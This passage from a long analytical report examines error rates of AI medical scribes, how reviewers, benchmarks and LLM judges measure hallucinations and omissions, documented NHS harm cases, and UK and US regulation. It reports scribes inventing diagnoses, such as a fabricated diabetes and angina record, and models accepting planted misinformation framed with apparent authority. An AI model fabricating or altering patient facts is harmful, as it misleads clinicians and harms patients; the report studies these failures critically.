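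The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups, so it doesn't describe any particular product either. One experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In another, doctors wrote the notes themselves, and their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions.

### From sentences to notes

A doctor signs a whole note, so the share of notes with an error is more useful than the share of sentences with one. The sentence error rate converts to a note error rate in the same way that the error rate for negated findings converted to a rate for whole radiology reports.

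Asgari's 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, or about 29 per note. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one in a note would be 1 − 0.9853^29, or 35%. Under that assumption, a company could truthfully report hallucinations in either 1.5% of sentences or about a third of notes. The table applies the same calculation to the other errors, using 110 sentences per transcript for omissions.

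| Error | Share of sentences | Average per note | Notes with at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 1.47% of note | 0.42 | 35% |
| Major hallucination | 0.65% of note | 0.19 | 17% |
| Omission | 3.45% of transcript | 3.8 | 98% |
| Major omission | 0.58% of transcript | 0.64 | 47% |

Clustering probably makes the true shares somewhat lower, since the 54 hallucinations from the worst experiment can have affected at most 25 notes.

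The 35% is only coincidentally close to the 31.3% of notes with a verified error in the audit of three commercial scribes. That audit also counted omissions, left out most trivial errors and tested products three years newer than the model in Asgari's study.

### How common are omissions?

Four other studies agree that omissions are the most common error, but their figures look very different.

| Study | Notes | How reviewers found errors | Errors | Omissions |
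|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg, 2024 | 42 by ChatGPT-4 | Checklist of expected facts | 23.6 per case | 86.3% of errors |
| Biro, 2025 | 44 by two scribes | Free reading | 2.9 per note | 83% and 54% of errors |
| Anderson, 2025 | 70 by five scribes | Checklist of expected facts | 16.4 per case | 76.3% of errors |
| Taylor, 2026 | 356 by one scribe | Physicians' judgement of their own visits | Not counted | In 18% of notes |

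Two of the studies probably found so many more errors because they used checklists. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) listed the facts that a complete note should contain and counted each missing fact as an error. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reused that study's 14 simulated visits and checklists, and found that an average of 26.3% of the expected facts were missing or wrong.

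In the study by Biro and colleagues, medical residents read scripts of real visits aloud to the scribes, then looked for errors in the drafts without a checklist. They may have missed some omissions, which are harder to spot than wrong statements because the reader has to remember the missing fact.

The physicians in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues had a harder task, because they typically judged a note about four hours after the visit and had no script to remember. The 18% is also in a different unit from the other figures. The physicians reported 142 problems, counting each type at most once per note, and 64 (45%) were omissions. The rest were 41 hallucinations, 33 things said in the visit that the scribe wrongly included or attributed, and 4 cases of bias. On this scale, Taylor's result is much closer to the lower of Biro's two figures.

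Some of the variation comes from the products. Biro's reviewers found nearly the same number of errors in both scribes, 66 and 61, but 55 of one scribe's errors were omissions, compared with 33 of the other's. The scribe with fewer omissions had more irrelevant or misplaced text.

Hose and colleagues also report a scribe test with 66 errors over 11 visits, 83% of them omissions. Those numbers match the results for one of the products Biro tested, and both teams worked at the MedStar health system, so this is probably the same test and not separate confirmation.

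In the three-scribe audit, by contrast, only 23.1% of the verified errors were omissions. Fox and colleagues attribute this to their strict reviewers, who accepted 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. They also examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the reviewers had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A pharmacist who checks only the allergy heading might well call such a fact missing.

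### Grading the harm

Most studies also grade how much harm an error could do if nobody corrected it, but they use different scales.

| Study | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hose | Low, moderate or high | 55% of scribe errors low, 45% moderate |
| Asgari | Minor or major | 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions major |
| Anderson | 0 to 4 (risk of death) | 3.0 errors per case scored 2 or more |
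| Williams | 0 to 7 (risk of death) | Average of 0.57 |
| Taylor | 0 to 5 (serious, imminent risk) | 5.3% of notes had an error scored 4 or 5 |

Anderson and Williams both adapted a scale from the same US government agency, but a score of 4 means possible death in one study and possible permanent harm in the other.

Averages can also hide the rare errors that matter most. Williams's average harm score was only 0.57 out of 7, but one error scored 6. GPT-4's summary for a patient with migraine gave the diagnosis as vertigo probably caused by a stroke, which the model had invented to fill a blanked-out passage.

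Asgari and colleagues try to account for rare but serious errors with a method from medical device safety. For each type of major error, they combine its likelihood with its worst plausible consequence, from minor upset for one patient to the deaths of several. However, 25 notes per experiment are too few to estimate low likelihoods. The "very low" class covers errors in under 1% of notes, but an error type that never appears in 25 notes could still have a true rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence.

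Doctors' scores depend on the patient as well as the type of error. In Taylor's pilot, one scribe note changed a conditional instruction about continuing a drug to "take for one month", and the physician scored this error 2 out of 5. Another physician gave a 5 to a note that left out a CT scan.

Turning a definite plan into a tentative one can be just as dangerous as overstating certainty. In one of the simulated visits, a doctor treating pneumonia with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ordered immediate admission and an antibiotic. A free scribe wrote that admission "would be considered" and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection. This was the only error that Anderson and colleagues thought could kill the patient. ChatGPT-4 had made a similar mistake in Kernberg's earlier test, postponing a decision to admit a patient with pneumonia. Neither Hose's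 scheme nor Asgari's has a category for this kind of error.

### Changing only the reviewer's instruction

To measure how much the reviewer's strictness matters, Fox and colleagues took 115 notes from their audit, for which Claude Opus 5 had proposed 1,295 important errors. The same model then reviewed each proposal under two instructions. The strict instruction, which the audit had used, was to reject anything defensible. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if the problem was minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and settings were the same in both reviews.

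| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction added 902 errors and removed none. The choice of model had a smaller effect, but under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second and third model to Claude Opus 5 barely changed the total.

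Strictness affected some types of error far more than others. The lenient reviewer accepted 88.5% of the proposals about text under the wrong heading, while the strict panel accepted 4.3%. A misplaced fact is easy to defend, but most reviewers would still move it.

The count of hardened uncertainty also depends on how strict the reviewer is. In the full audit, the strict panel accepted 25 of 552 proposed cases of hardened plans or possibilities and 24 of 167 proposed reversed denials. In the sample, the lenient reviewer accepted at least 63% of proposals for every error type with enough cases. If that held for the full audit, there would be at least 348 hardened plans or possibilities and 105 reversed denials. Both counts would be several times the published ones, and the gap between them would be much wider.

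Neither standard gives the true rate. A doctor with ten minutes to check a clinic's notes may want only the errors that a strict review would confirm, while a hospital choosing a product may want to know about everything its staff will have to fix. Asking clinicians doesn't settle the matter either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

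Scribe companies have found similar effects in their own products. In one company's study, also cited by Fox and colleagues, counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported cut the rate of flagged problems on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, argue that without standardised measurement nobody can compare systems or track them over time. NHS England expects health organisations to get an error rate from their scribe supplier, but Fox and colleagues point out that NHS England sets no standard for calculating it. A buyer therefore needs the reviewers' instructions as well as the error rate, and can fairly compare two products only if the same reviewers judged both on the same consultations.

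### Clinicians' notes as the answer key

Many tests score an AI's note against one a clinician wrote for the same consultation, which assumes that the clinician's note is right. In their work on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in the UK collection and 7.1 in the US one.

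In the UK notes, 56% of all discrepancies, including trivial ones, were missing facts. The next most common were outright errors, followed by uncertain statements recorded as certain. For example, one clinician told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. An AI note scored against that note would lose marks for keeping the "I think", and if it included a fact the clinician had left out, that fact could look like a fabrication.

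A clinician's note with discrepancies isn't necessarily unsafe, because a good note is much shorter than the conversation and clinicians leave out some facts on purpose. But Fox and colleagues graded a third of the discrepancies in the UK notes as critical, so deliberate brevity is unlikely to explain them all.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a test of seven scribes, avoided the problem by comparing their notes with transcripts that a person had checked. Transcripts are a better standard for what people said, but they leave out what the doctor saw. If a doctor notices a limp and records it in the note without mentioning it aloud, a reviewer with only the transcript would count a true observation as a fabrication.

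## How do these errors reach patients, and what harm is documented?

An error in an AI draft can reach a patient when a clinician signs the draft without correcting the error and someone else later acts on the record. In a 2025 test, most doctors failed to correct the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages. The harm documented so far is mostly distress caused by false diagnoses, and the best-known British cases include no confirmed physical injury. But Britain's official reporting system received only five reports about AI scribes in a year, so it could easily have missed serious harm.

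### "Null demyelination"

A patient in England had a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the protective coating around the nerves. An AI scribe left out "null", and the patient was wrongly told they had demyelination, which occurs in multiple sclerosis. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, collected the case, and Stanciuc retells it from a report in the *Guardian*.

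"Null" is an unusual way to record a negative result, so a scribe that handles ordinary negations well could still fail on this one. The scribe may have transcribed the word incorrectly, or its language model may have dropped it while summarising. Stanciuc doesn't report which, or whether the patient had further tests or treatment before someone found the mistake.

Healthwatch England also collected three errors involving drugs:

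- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medication.
- A scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant. The doctor had neither prescribed it nor discussed it.

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes a patient who works in healthcare and found a misdiagnosis in an AI summary. The patient eventually had it corrected, but described the experience as "very traumatising" and objected to being told it was a typo. This could be the demyelination case, so it isn't safe to count the two separately. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes in the NHS app that matched neither their memory of the appointment nor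 what they had meant to say.

These stories came from a survey open to anyone, which 44 people answered. They are evidence that such errors get past clinicians, but they can't be used to estimate how often. They probably also give a skewed picture of which errors are common, because patients are more likely to notice that a note lists a disease they don't have than that it omits an allergy or records them as denying a symptom they mentioned.

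### A false record of diabetes

In the most detailed public case, an error survived after a reviewer had spotted it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-20s who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening in London, although he had never had diabetes.

The man had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His GP practice used Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that suggests codes and a summary for each incoming document. The summary in his record described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", along with type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses. It didn't mention tonsillitis. It listed the sender as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

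A person checked the summary before filing it, as the practice's rules required for every summary. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, the reviewer spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. That entry apparently led to the eye screening invitation. The next day, a nurse seeing the man for a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis, and together they found the AI summary.

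Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The second view is a more convincing explanation of the risk, because the reviewer did save the wrong file, but the mistake would have been harmless if the draft had been roughly right.

This error was a fabrication rather than a misread negation. The address looks like placeholder text, so the tool may have had little or no real content to summarise and invented a patient instead. The cause is unknown because Anima Health didn't answer Nolan's questions.

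Information can also get lost before the appointment. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) includes a patient's complaint about Anima's triage system, in which people describe their problem before seeing a doctor. The patient wrote that several times the GP clearly hadn't seen the information they had entered, and that this "led to things being missed". The patient blamed the AI's summaries, but the same thing would have happened if the GP hadn't opened the form.

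### How many errors do doctors catch?

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages. Each message came with a draft reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it, and four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors.

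All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately address the errors, and that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft untouched, and roughly six more edited it but left the error in. Researchers often measure clinicians' review by how much they edit, which can miss this kind of failure. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in real pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Those edits don't show that the clinicians checked the drafts carefully,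 because a doctor can rewrite the greeting, shorten two paragraphs and still miss a wrong dose.

The simulation may exaggerate the problem for scribes. Its physicians were answering fictitious patients, whereas a doctor who checks a scribe's note has just heard the conversation. The simulation was also small, and because it had only four planted errors, the result depends heavily on how hard they were to spot.

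Evidence about consultation notes is weaker but more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, the notes in that study came from speech recognition software, which typically errs by mishearing a word. The wrong word often looks odd on the page, while a language model's errors usually appear in fluent sentences.

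In the audit of three commercial scribes, 31.3% of drafts had at least one verified error. If doctors removed errors as effectively as in the speech recognition study, about 4% of signed notes would still have one. If they missed the same share as Biro's physicians, 20% to 23% would. Both estimates assume one error per faulty note, and neither the speech recognition study nor Biro's tested doctors on a modern scribe's notes, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

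Careful checking also takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. Health services adopt scribes largely to save time. Healthwatch England mentions a study of nine NHS services in London in which scribes shortened appointments and allowed more patients to be seen. If a clinic fills the saved time with more appointments, its doctors have less time to check drafts.

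Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting an AI drafting system to how each physician communicates can improve accuracy by 33% and reduce editing by 26%. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, still doesn't expect AI to answer patients without a clinician editing the reply first.

### When another model reads the record

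After a clinician signs a note, another language model may summarise the record or answer questions about it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested how well models detect false statements in such records (*The Lancet Digital Health*, February 2026).

The researchers took real discharge notes from an American hospital database, and two physicians added one fabricated recommendation to each note. One note, quoted in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". The researchers also used 140 health myths from social media and short clinical scenarios written by physicians. They then asked the models to identify any medically incorrect or fabricated information.

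*Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* describes tests of 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, although Mount Sinai, where some of the researchers work, reports nine models and more than a million prompts. The models accepted nearly a third of the false claims overall, but almost half of those in discharge notes. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted under 25%. The study appeared in February, so its models date from 2025 or earlier.

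Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the difference in how often models accept misinformation to the apparent authority of the source. Part of the study it covers supports this. When the prompt added an appeal to authority, the models accepted more of the false claims in discharge notes. When it appealed to popularity instead, overall acceptance fell to about one in eight.

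But the discharge notes and the social media posts contained different claims. A model's training data probably included many articles debunking popular myths, but none about a recommendation that two physicians had just made up. A fairer comparison would put the same false sentence in both settings.

Models would probably catch fewer errors from scribes than these results suggest. The researchers told the models to look for false information, which a doctor asking for a summary wouldn't normally do. The false claims in the study were also bad advice for any patient, so a model could in principle reject them using general medical knowledge. A scribe's error such as "The patient has demyelination" is medically plausible but untrue of that particular patient, so even a model that rejected all the false advice in the study could repeat it, unless it also had the original test result.

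### How much harm is on record?

The published British cases say little about what happened to the patients afterwards.

| Error | Who noticed it | Known effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| "Null demyelination" became demyelination | Not reported | False news of nerve damage |
| Misdiagnosis in a summary | The patient, who works in healthcare | Distress |
| False diabetes and angina | A nurse and the patient | Brief worry and a needless invitation |
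| Drug with a similar name | Not reported | Not reported |
| Missing instruction about migraine drugs | Not reported | Not reported |
| Advice to continue Prozac | Not reported | Not reported |

The first three are documented cases of harm, though mild by the standards of medical accidents. The last three could have been near misses or could have affected treatment. For example, a patient who didn't know to ask for a repeat prescription might have gone without migraine medication. The randomised trial of two scribes in California also recorded one mild adverse event.

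Near misses are errors that someone caught in time, such as the instruction to "continue chemotherapy" that a Dutch heart clinic found in a scribe's draft. They must be far more common than the published examples, because few doctors who correct a dangerous draft would write it up.

Most of the alarming figures about AI scribes, including the shares of errors graded "critical" or "major", measure inferred risk rather than actual harm or near misses. The Ontario auditor's warning, quoted in Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), that such errors could "potentially result in inadequate or harmful treatment plans" is also about inferred risk, because the evidence came from simulated consultations.

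The shortage of documented harm is only partly reassuring, because harm may be going unreported. Pulse (2025) reported that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of drugs and medical devices, had asked doctors to report suspected inaccuracies in AI notes through its Yellow Card scheme. One reader commented that this seemed odd, because the notes were presumably only a first draft. A doctor who thinks that way will correct an error without reporting it.

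HSJ (2026) found that the Yellow Card scheme received five reports about AI scribes in the 12 months to the beginning of May 2026. They concerned incorrect information, problems with saving files, and consent. About 40% of UK GPs have said they used a scribe, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*. HSJ also searched the Yellow Card website for the 23 scribe suppliers registered with NHS England and found only three. The MHRA added the other 20 after HSJ asked about them.

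Patients can't easily supply the missing information. In a YouGov poll for Healthwatch England, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of an AI scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but some patients may have had errors in their records without suspecting that an AI caused them. If the clinic has deleted the recording and the transcript, it can also be impossible to tell whether the scribe dropped a "no" or the doctor never said it.

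HSSIB, the English safety investigator studying AI scribes in hospitals, has asked patients, families and staff to describe their experiences. Their accounts could reveal cases the reporting system missed, but they still won't show how often such cases occur.

### Clinicians' own mistakes

Patients have also found many errors in their records that nobody attributes to AI. *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*, published by Pharmacy Business, reports another Healthwatch England survey, in which people described problems ranging from wrong personal details to missing diagnoses, treatments and medications. That 25% can't be compared with a scribe's error rate per note, because it is the share of people who spotted an error anywhere in their record, which can contain decades of entries.

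In direct comparisons by Asgari and colleagues and the US Veterans Health Administration, clinicians' notes mostly did better than AI-generated ones, though not on hallucinations. Healthwatch England concludes that it is unclear whether AI scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians. One of its 44 respondents found an AI-assisted clinic letter more accurate than some earlier letters.

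Notes typed by doctors and notes written by scribes might carry different risks even if their error rates were equal. A doctor who types "no chest pain" has thought about chest pain, which may not be true of one who signs a scribe's note. The University of Edinburgh's review of 27 articles found reports of clinicians who didn't recognise their own notes, or didn't remember the patient at the next visit. These clinicians would find it hard to correct the record a month later. But a doctor who isn't typing can pay more attention to the patient and may ask better questions.

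Scribes could also affect what patients are willing to say. In the YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, 48% said they would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 29% at an appointment about sexual health, 28% about mental health and 23% about domestic abuse. If a patient doesn't mention abuse because a device is recording, the note will lack context the doctor needs, and even a perfect transcript won't show that anything is missing. The poll measured comfort, so it doesn't show how many patients withhold information.

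### Who is responsible for catching the errors?

In England, responsibility falls mainly on the clinician. NHS guidance for patients and staff, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, requires people who use scribes to check notes and letters before adding them to a record, and makes them responsible for keeping the record correct. The poll suggests that patients want this, since 69% would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output.

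NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also tells hospitals and practices to audit clinical documents regularly, and warns that they may be liable for claims. They can choose from a national registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete. NHS England's 2026 letter to health service leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, asks boards to train staff, set up clear incident reporting and consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Biro's results suggest that this bias, or something like it, is a serious weakness in any system that relies on a clinician's sign-off.

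The MHRA sent that letter jointly with NHS England on 29 July 2026, the day it published MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The guidance applies to Great Britain and decides whether a scribe is a medical device by its intended purpose, as set out in the maker's instructions, labels and advertising. It includes these examples:

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
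| Organises the conversation into problem and medication lists for review | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record for review | No |
| Only summarises, but the maker claims it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

Under these rules, a scribe that drops "null" from a test result doesn't become a medical device, because the maker intended it only to summarise. The MHRA expects makers to reduce known hazards such as hallucination through the product's design before resorting to warnings. But for products that aren't devices, the MHRA leaves responsibility for safe use with the organisations that buy them.

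The Royal College of Physicians objected that similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them. It also argued that it is hard to distinguish a summary that informs diagnosis or treatment from decision support. The MHRA's examples support the first point, since the product with the "guides diagnosis" claim works exactly like the one in the table's first row. The second point is harder to settle, because almost any accurate note informs treatment, including one that a doctor typed. Ordinary record software could therefore count as a medical device under this test.

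Classing a tool as a medical device wouldn't guarantee much protection. Annie, the tool in the diabetes case, was already registered with the MHRA as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, found that many makers of AI products classify them as Class I themselves, so little is known about the products' risks and benefits. It suggested that some may need more oversight before use, as reported in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

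The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it wants new AI models to start under close supervision, regulators to monitor AI devices for as long as they are in use, and the public to be able to search for incidents involving a particular device. It also recommended a better Yellow Card scheme, and contracts that divide responsibilities so that front-line staff aren't "left carrying the full weight". The government and the MHRA promised a formal response. The monitoring and public incident records are for medical devices, which don't currently include scribes that only summarise. The commission also wants to update the definition of a device, which could change this.

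In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of health software, including software for administrative support, from the legal definition of a medical device. Companies that sell scribes only for writing notes generally rely on such exclusions, and their products can reach clinics without Food and Drug Administration review. Software that analyses a patient's data to suggest a diagnosis may still count as a device. As in England, the clinician has to vouch for the note, because Medicare's rules for hospitals require the person responsible for the care to authenticate each entry in the record.

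## Can a second model catch the errors before a clinician signs?

A second language model can catch many wrong statements in a draft note, but it misses most omissions. In a benchmark from August 2026, the more sensitive of the two best detectors flagged 37% of notes from which researchers had removed a fact, along with 6% of complete notes. It raised far more false alarms on notes written by commercial AI scribes. Hospitals that want to run a checker on their own computers face a harder problem, because most open models in another August 2026 study could barely tell a note with an error from its corrected version.

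### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge reads the transcript of a consultation, the draft note, and instructions on what to look for. It returns a verdict, a score or a list of problems, which a clinician can see before signing. A simple judge costs about half a cent per note, so a scribe company could afford to check every draft.

The instructions determine whether a judge treats a lost hedge as an error. A prompt printed in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) has the judge compare numbered claims with a summary written by the patient's own clinician and label each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed". A claim counts as contradicted if it reverses a negation or changes the degree of certainty, so "pneumonia" contradicts "possible pneumonia" and vice versa. If the summary doesn't mention a claim, the judge must label it "not addressed" even if it is plausible.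 That should stop the judge from accepting "no known allergies" merely because most patients have none.

This method checks only the claims in the draft, so it would not catch a penicillin allergy that the draft leaves out.

### 500 pairs of notes

Fox and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how well judges find such gaps. One of the judges they tested comes from Composo, the evaluation company they work for, and they designed one of the two detectors they recommend. They published the prompts and nearly all the judges' answers, so others can check the results.

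A fair test needs notes that certainly lack a particular fact. Clinicians' own notes can't serve as the complete versions, because they often disagree with the transcript. For most of the omissions, the team therefore worked in five steps:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list.
2. A model corrected the original note against the list, which produced a "clean" note.
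3. Another model marked every place where the clean note stated a given fact, and a second one checked the marks.
4. A program deleted the fact, either everywhere or only in its main place.
5. Two models from different families checked that the deletion had worked, that no other fact had gone with it, and that the note still read naturally.

The first step was reliable. In 27 consultations that the team wrote, the model found 646 of the 650 facts the writers had listed. Deleting a fact was much harder, because clinical notes repeat information and 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every mention of a fact passed the final check, and the team discarded the rest.

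The main test used 495 of the 500 pairs. The flawed note is missing a fact in 293 of them and contains something added or altered in the other 202.

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. In the first, a judge got full credit for giving the flawed note a lower score than its clean version, and half credit for a tie. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 43% of the omission pairs and tied in 41%, so its result was about 0.43 + 0.41/2, or 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

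A clinic never has an error-free version of a note to compare it with, so the second method gives the judge a single note and records whether the judge flags it. A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a judge that flagged every note would detect every omission.

### Good at wrong statements, poor at missing ones

The team tested eight judges, all using the same GPT model with reasoning switched off. The judges differed in whether the prompt covered only unsupported statements or also missing information, whether the output was a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the judge ran once or eight times.

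| Looks for | Answer | Times asked | Pairs: added or altered | Pairs: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Unsupported statements | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Unsupported statements | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Unsupported statements | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
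| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

None of these judges would be much use in a clinic for finding omissions. Two flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged nearly a third of the clean ones. The other six flagged both kinds of note at almost the same rate.

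The scores for added and altered content are much better, but they combine every kind of change, so they don't show how often a judge would catch a reversed denial or a dropped "possible".

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same gap. When the team repeated two of the designs with it, the scores were 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. One of the two designs detected about 20% of the omissions with 1% to 4% false alarms. No GPT design did this. Gemini can't run with its reasoning fully off, so either the model or the extra reasoning could explain the improvement. Doctors may not share the weakness, since the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages for Biro and colleagues missed omissions about as often as wrong statements.

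Judges seem to do better when they rate a whole summary. In a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues, described in *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a judge's ratings agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other. But agreement on overall ratings doesn't show that a judge can find individual errors.

### What failed and what helped

Changing the judge's instructions helped little. Composo's own judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors, and deleting it left the score for omissions about the same (0.518 before, 0.505 after). Telling the judge to report omissions raised the score to 0.556 and detection from 13% to 26%, but the judge still flagged 12% of clean notes. Asking a judge eight times instead of once raised the score by at most about 0.05.

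The gains from automatic prompt optimisation did not carry over to new consultations. The team's optimiser, GEPA, has a model read descriptions of a judge's mistakes and rewrite the prompt, then keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but lost 2.3 points on 47 others.

An earlier round of optimisation had produced a more useful prompt, although its first results were poor. The judge had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. At first it had no reasoning allowance and could write only a short answer, so it probably could not follow these steps. With a reasoning allowance, the judge using this prompt was the most sensitive detector in the study.

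The team's other detector, a pipeline of separate model calls, follows the same plan:

1. One call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another removes weak or duplicate facts, leaving about 38, and grades how much each one matters.
3. Further calls check whether each remaining fact is present in the note.
4. A rule flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

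A list gives the judge something to look for, which helps with the difficulty AbsenceBench found in detecting deleted lines, but the list alone accounts for only about a third of the improvement. On 131 omissions held out from the optimiser, an ordinary judge scored 0.570. Adding the list to its prompt raised this to 0.634, and a simpler version of the pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.786. Letting the ordinary judge reason at length without the list raised its score only to 0.670, so extra reasoning can't replace the separate checks.

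The final rule also affects how many omissions the pipeline catches. If the pipeline averaged its verdicts instead, one missing fact out of 38 would lower a note's score by less than three percentage points, which is less than the variation among complete notes. With both methods set to a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the rule caught 20.6% of these omissions and averaging caught 7.6%.

The benchmark may favour the pipeline, because Fox and colleagues built both by listing facts from a transcript. They reply that a cruder list-checking method, with different prompts, scored 0.801 on the same pairs. That result supports the general approach, but the benchmark may still favour list-checking methods.

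Better support comes from *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), in which a jury of LLMs checked whether summaries of hospital stays contained key facts. The jury agreed almost perfectly with the majority vote of seven physicians (kappa 0.81). However, clinicians had chosen the key facts, so the models didn't have to work out what was important.

### What the detectors would do with 1,000 notes

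On the full benchmark, the pipeline detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. With at least two of three runs required to agree, the single prompt detected 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. Both did better on omissions graded critical, with the pipeline detecting 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%.

In the audit of three commercial scribes, 87 of the 565 notes (15.4%) had a verified omission. At that rate, 154 of 1,000 notes would have one and 846 would not. The first two rows of the table apply the benchmark's detection and false-alarm rates to these 1,000 notes. The other rows use rates from a further test on 261 of the audited notes, including all 87 with a verified omission.

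| Detector | Source of the rates | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Benchmark | 38 | 116 | 23 | 62% |
| Single prompt | Benchmark | 57 | 97 | 53 | 52% |
| Pipeline | Scribe notes | 80 | 74 | 190 | 30% |
| Single prompt | Scribe notes | 131 | 23 | 374 | 26% |
| Single prompt, new cutoff | Scribe notes | 50 | 104 | 44 | 53% |

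At the benchmark rates, the single prompt would catch 19 more notes than the pipeline but raise 30 more false alarms. With either detector, a clinician who trusted every unflagged note would sign roughly 100 notes that contain an omission.

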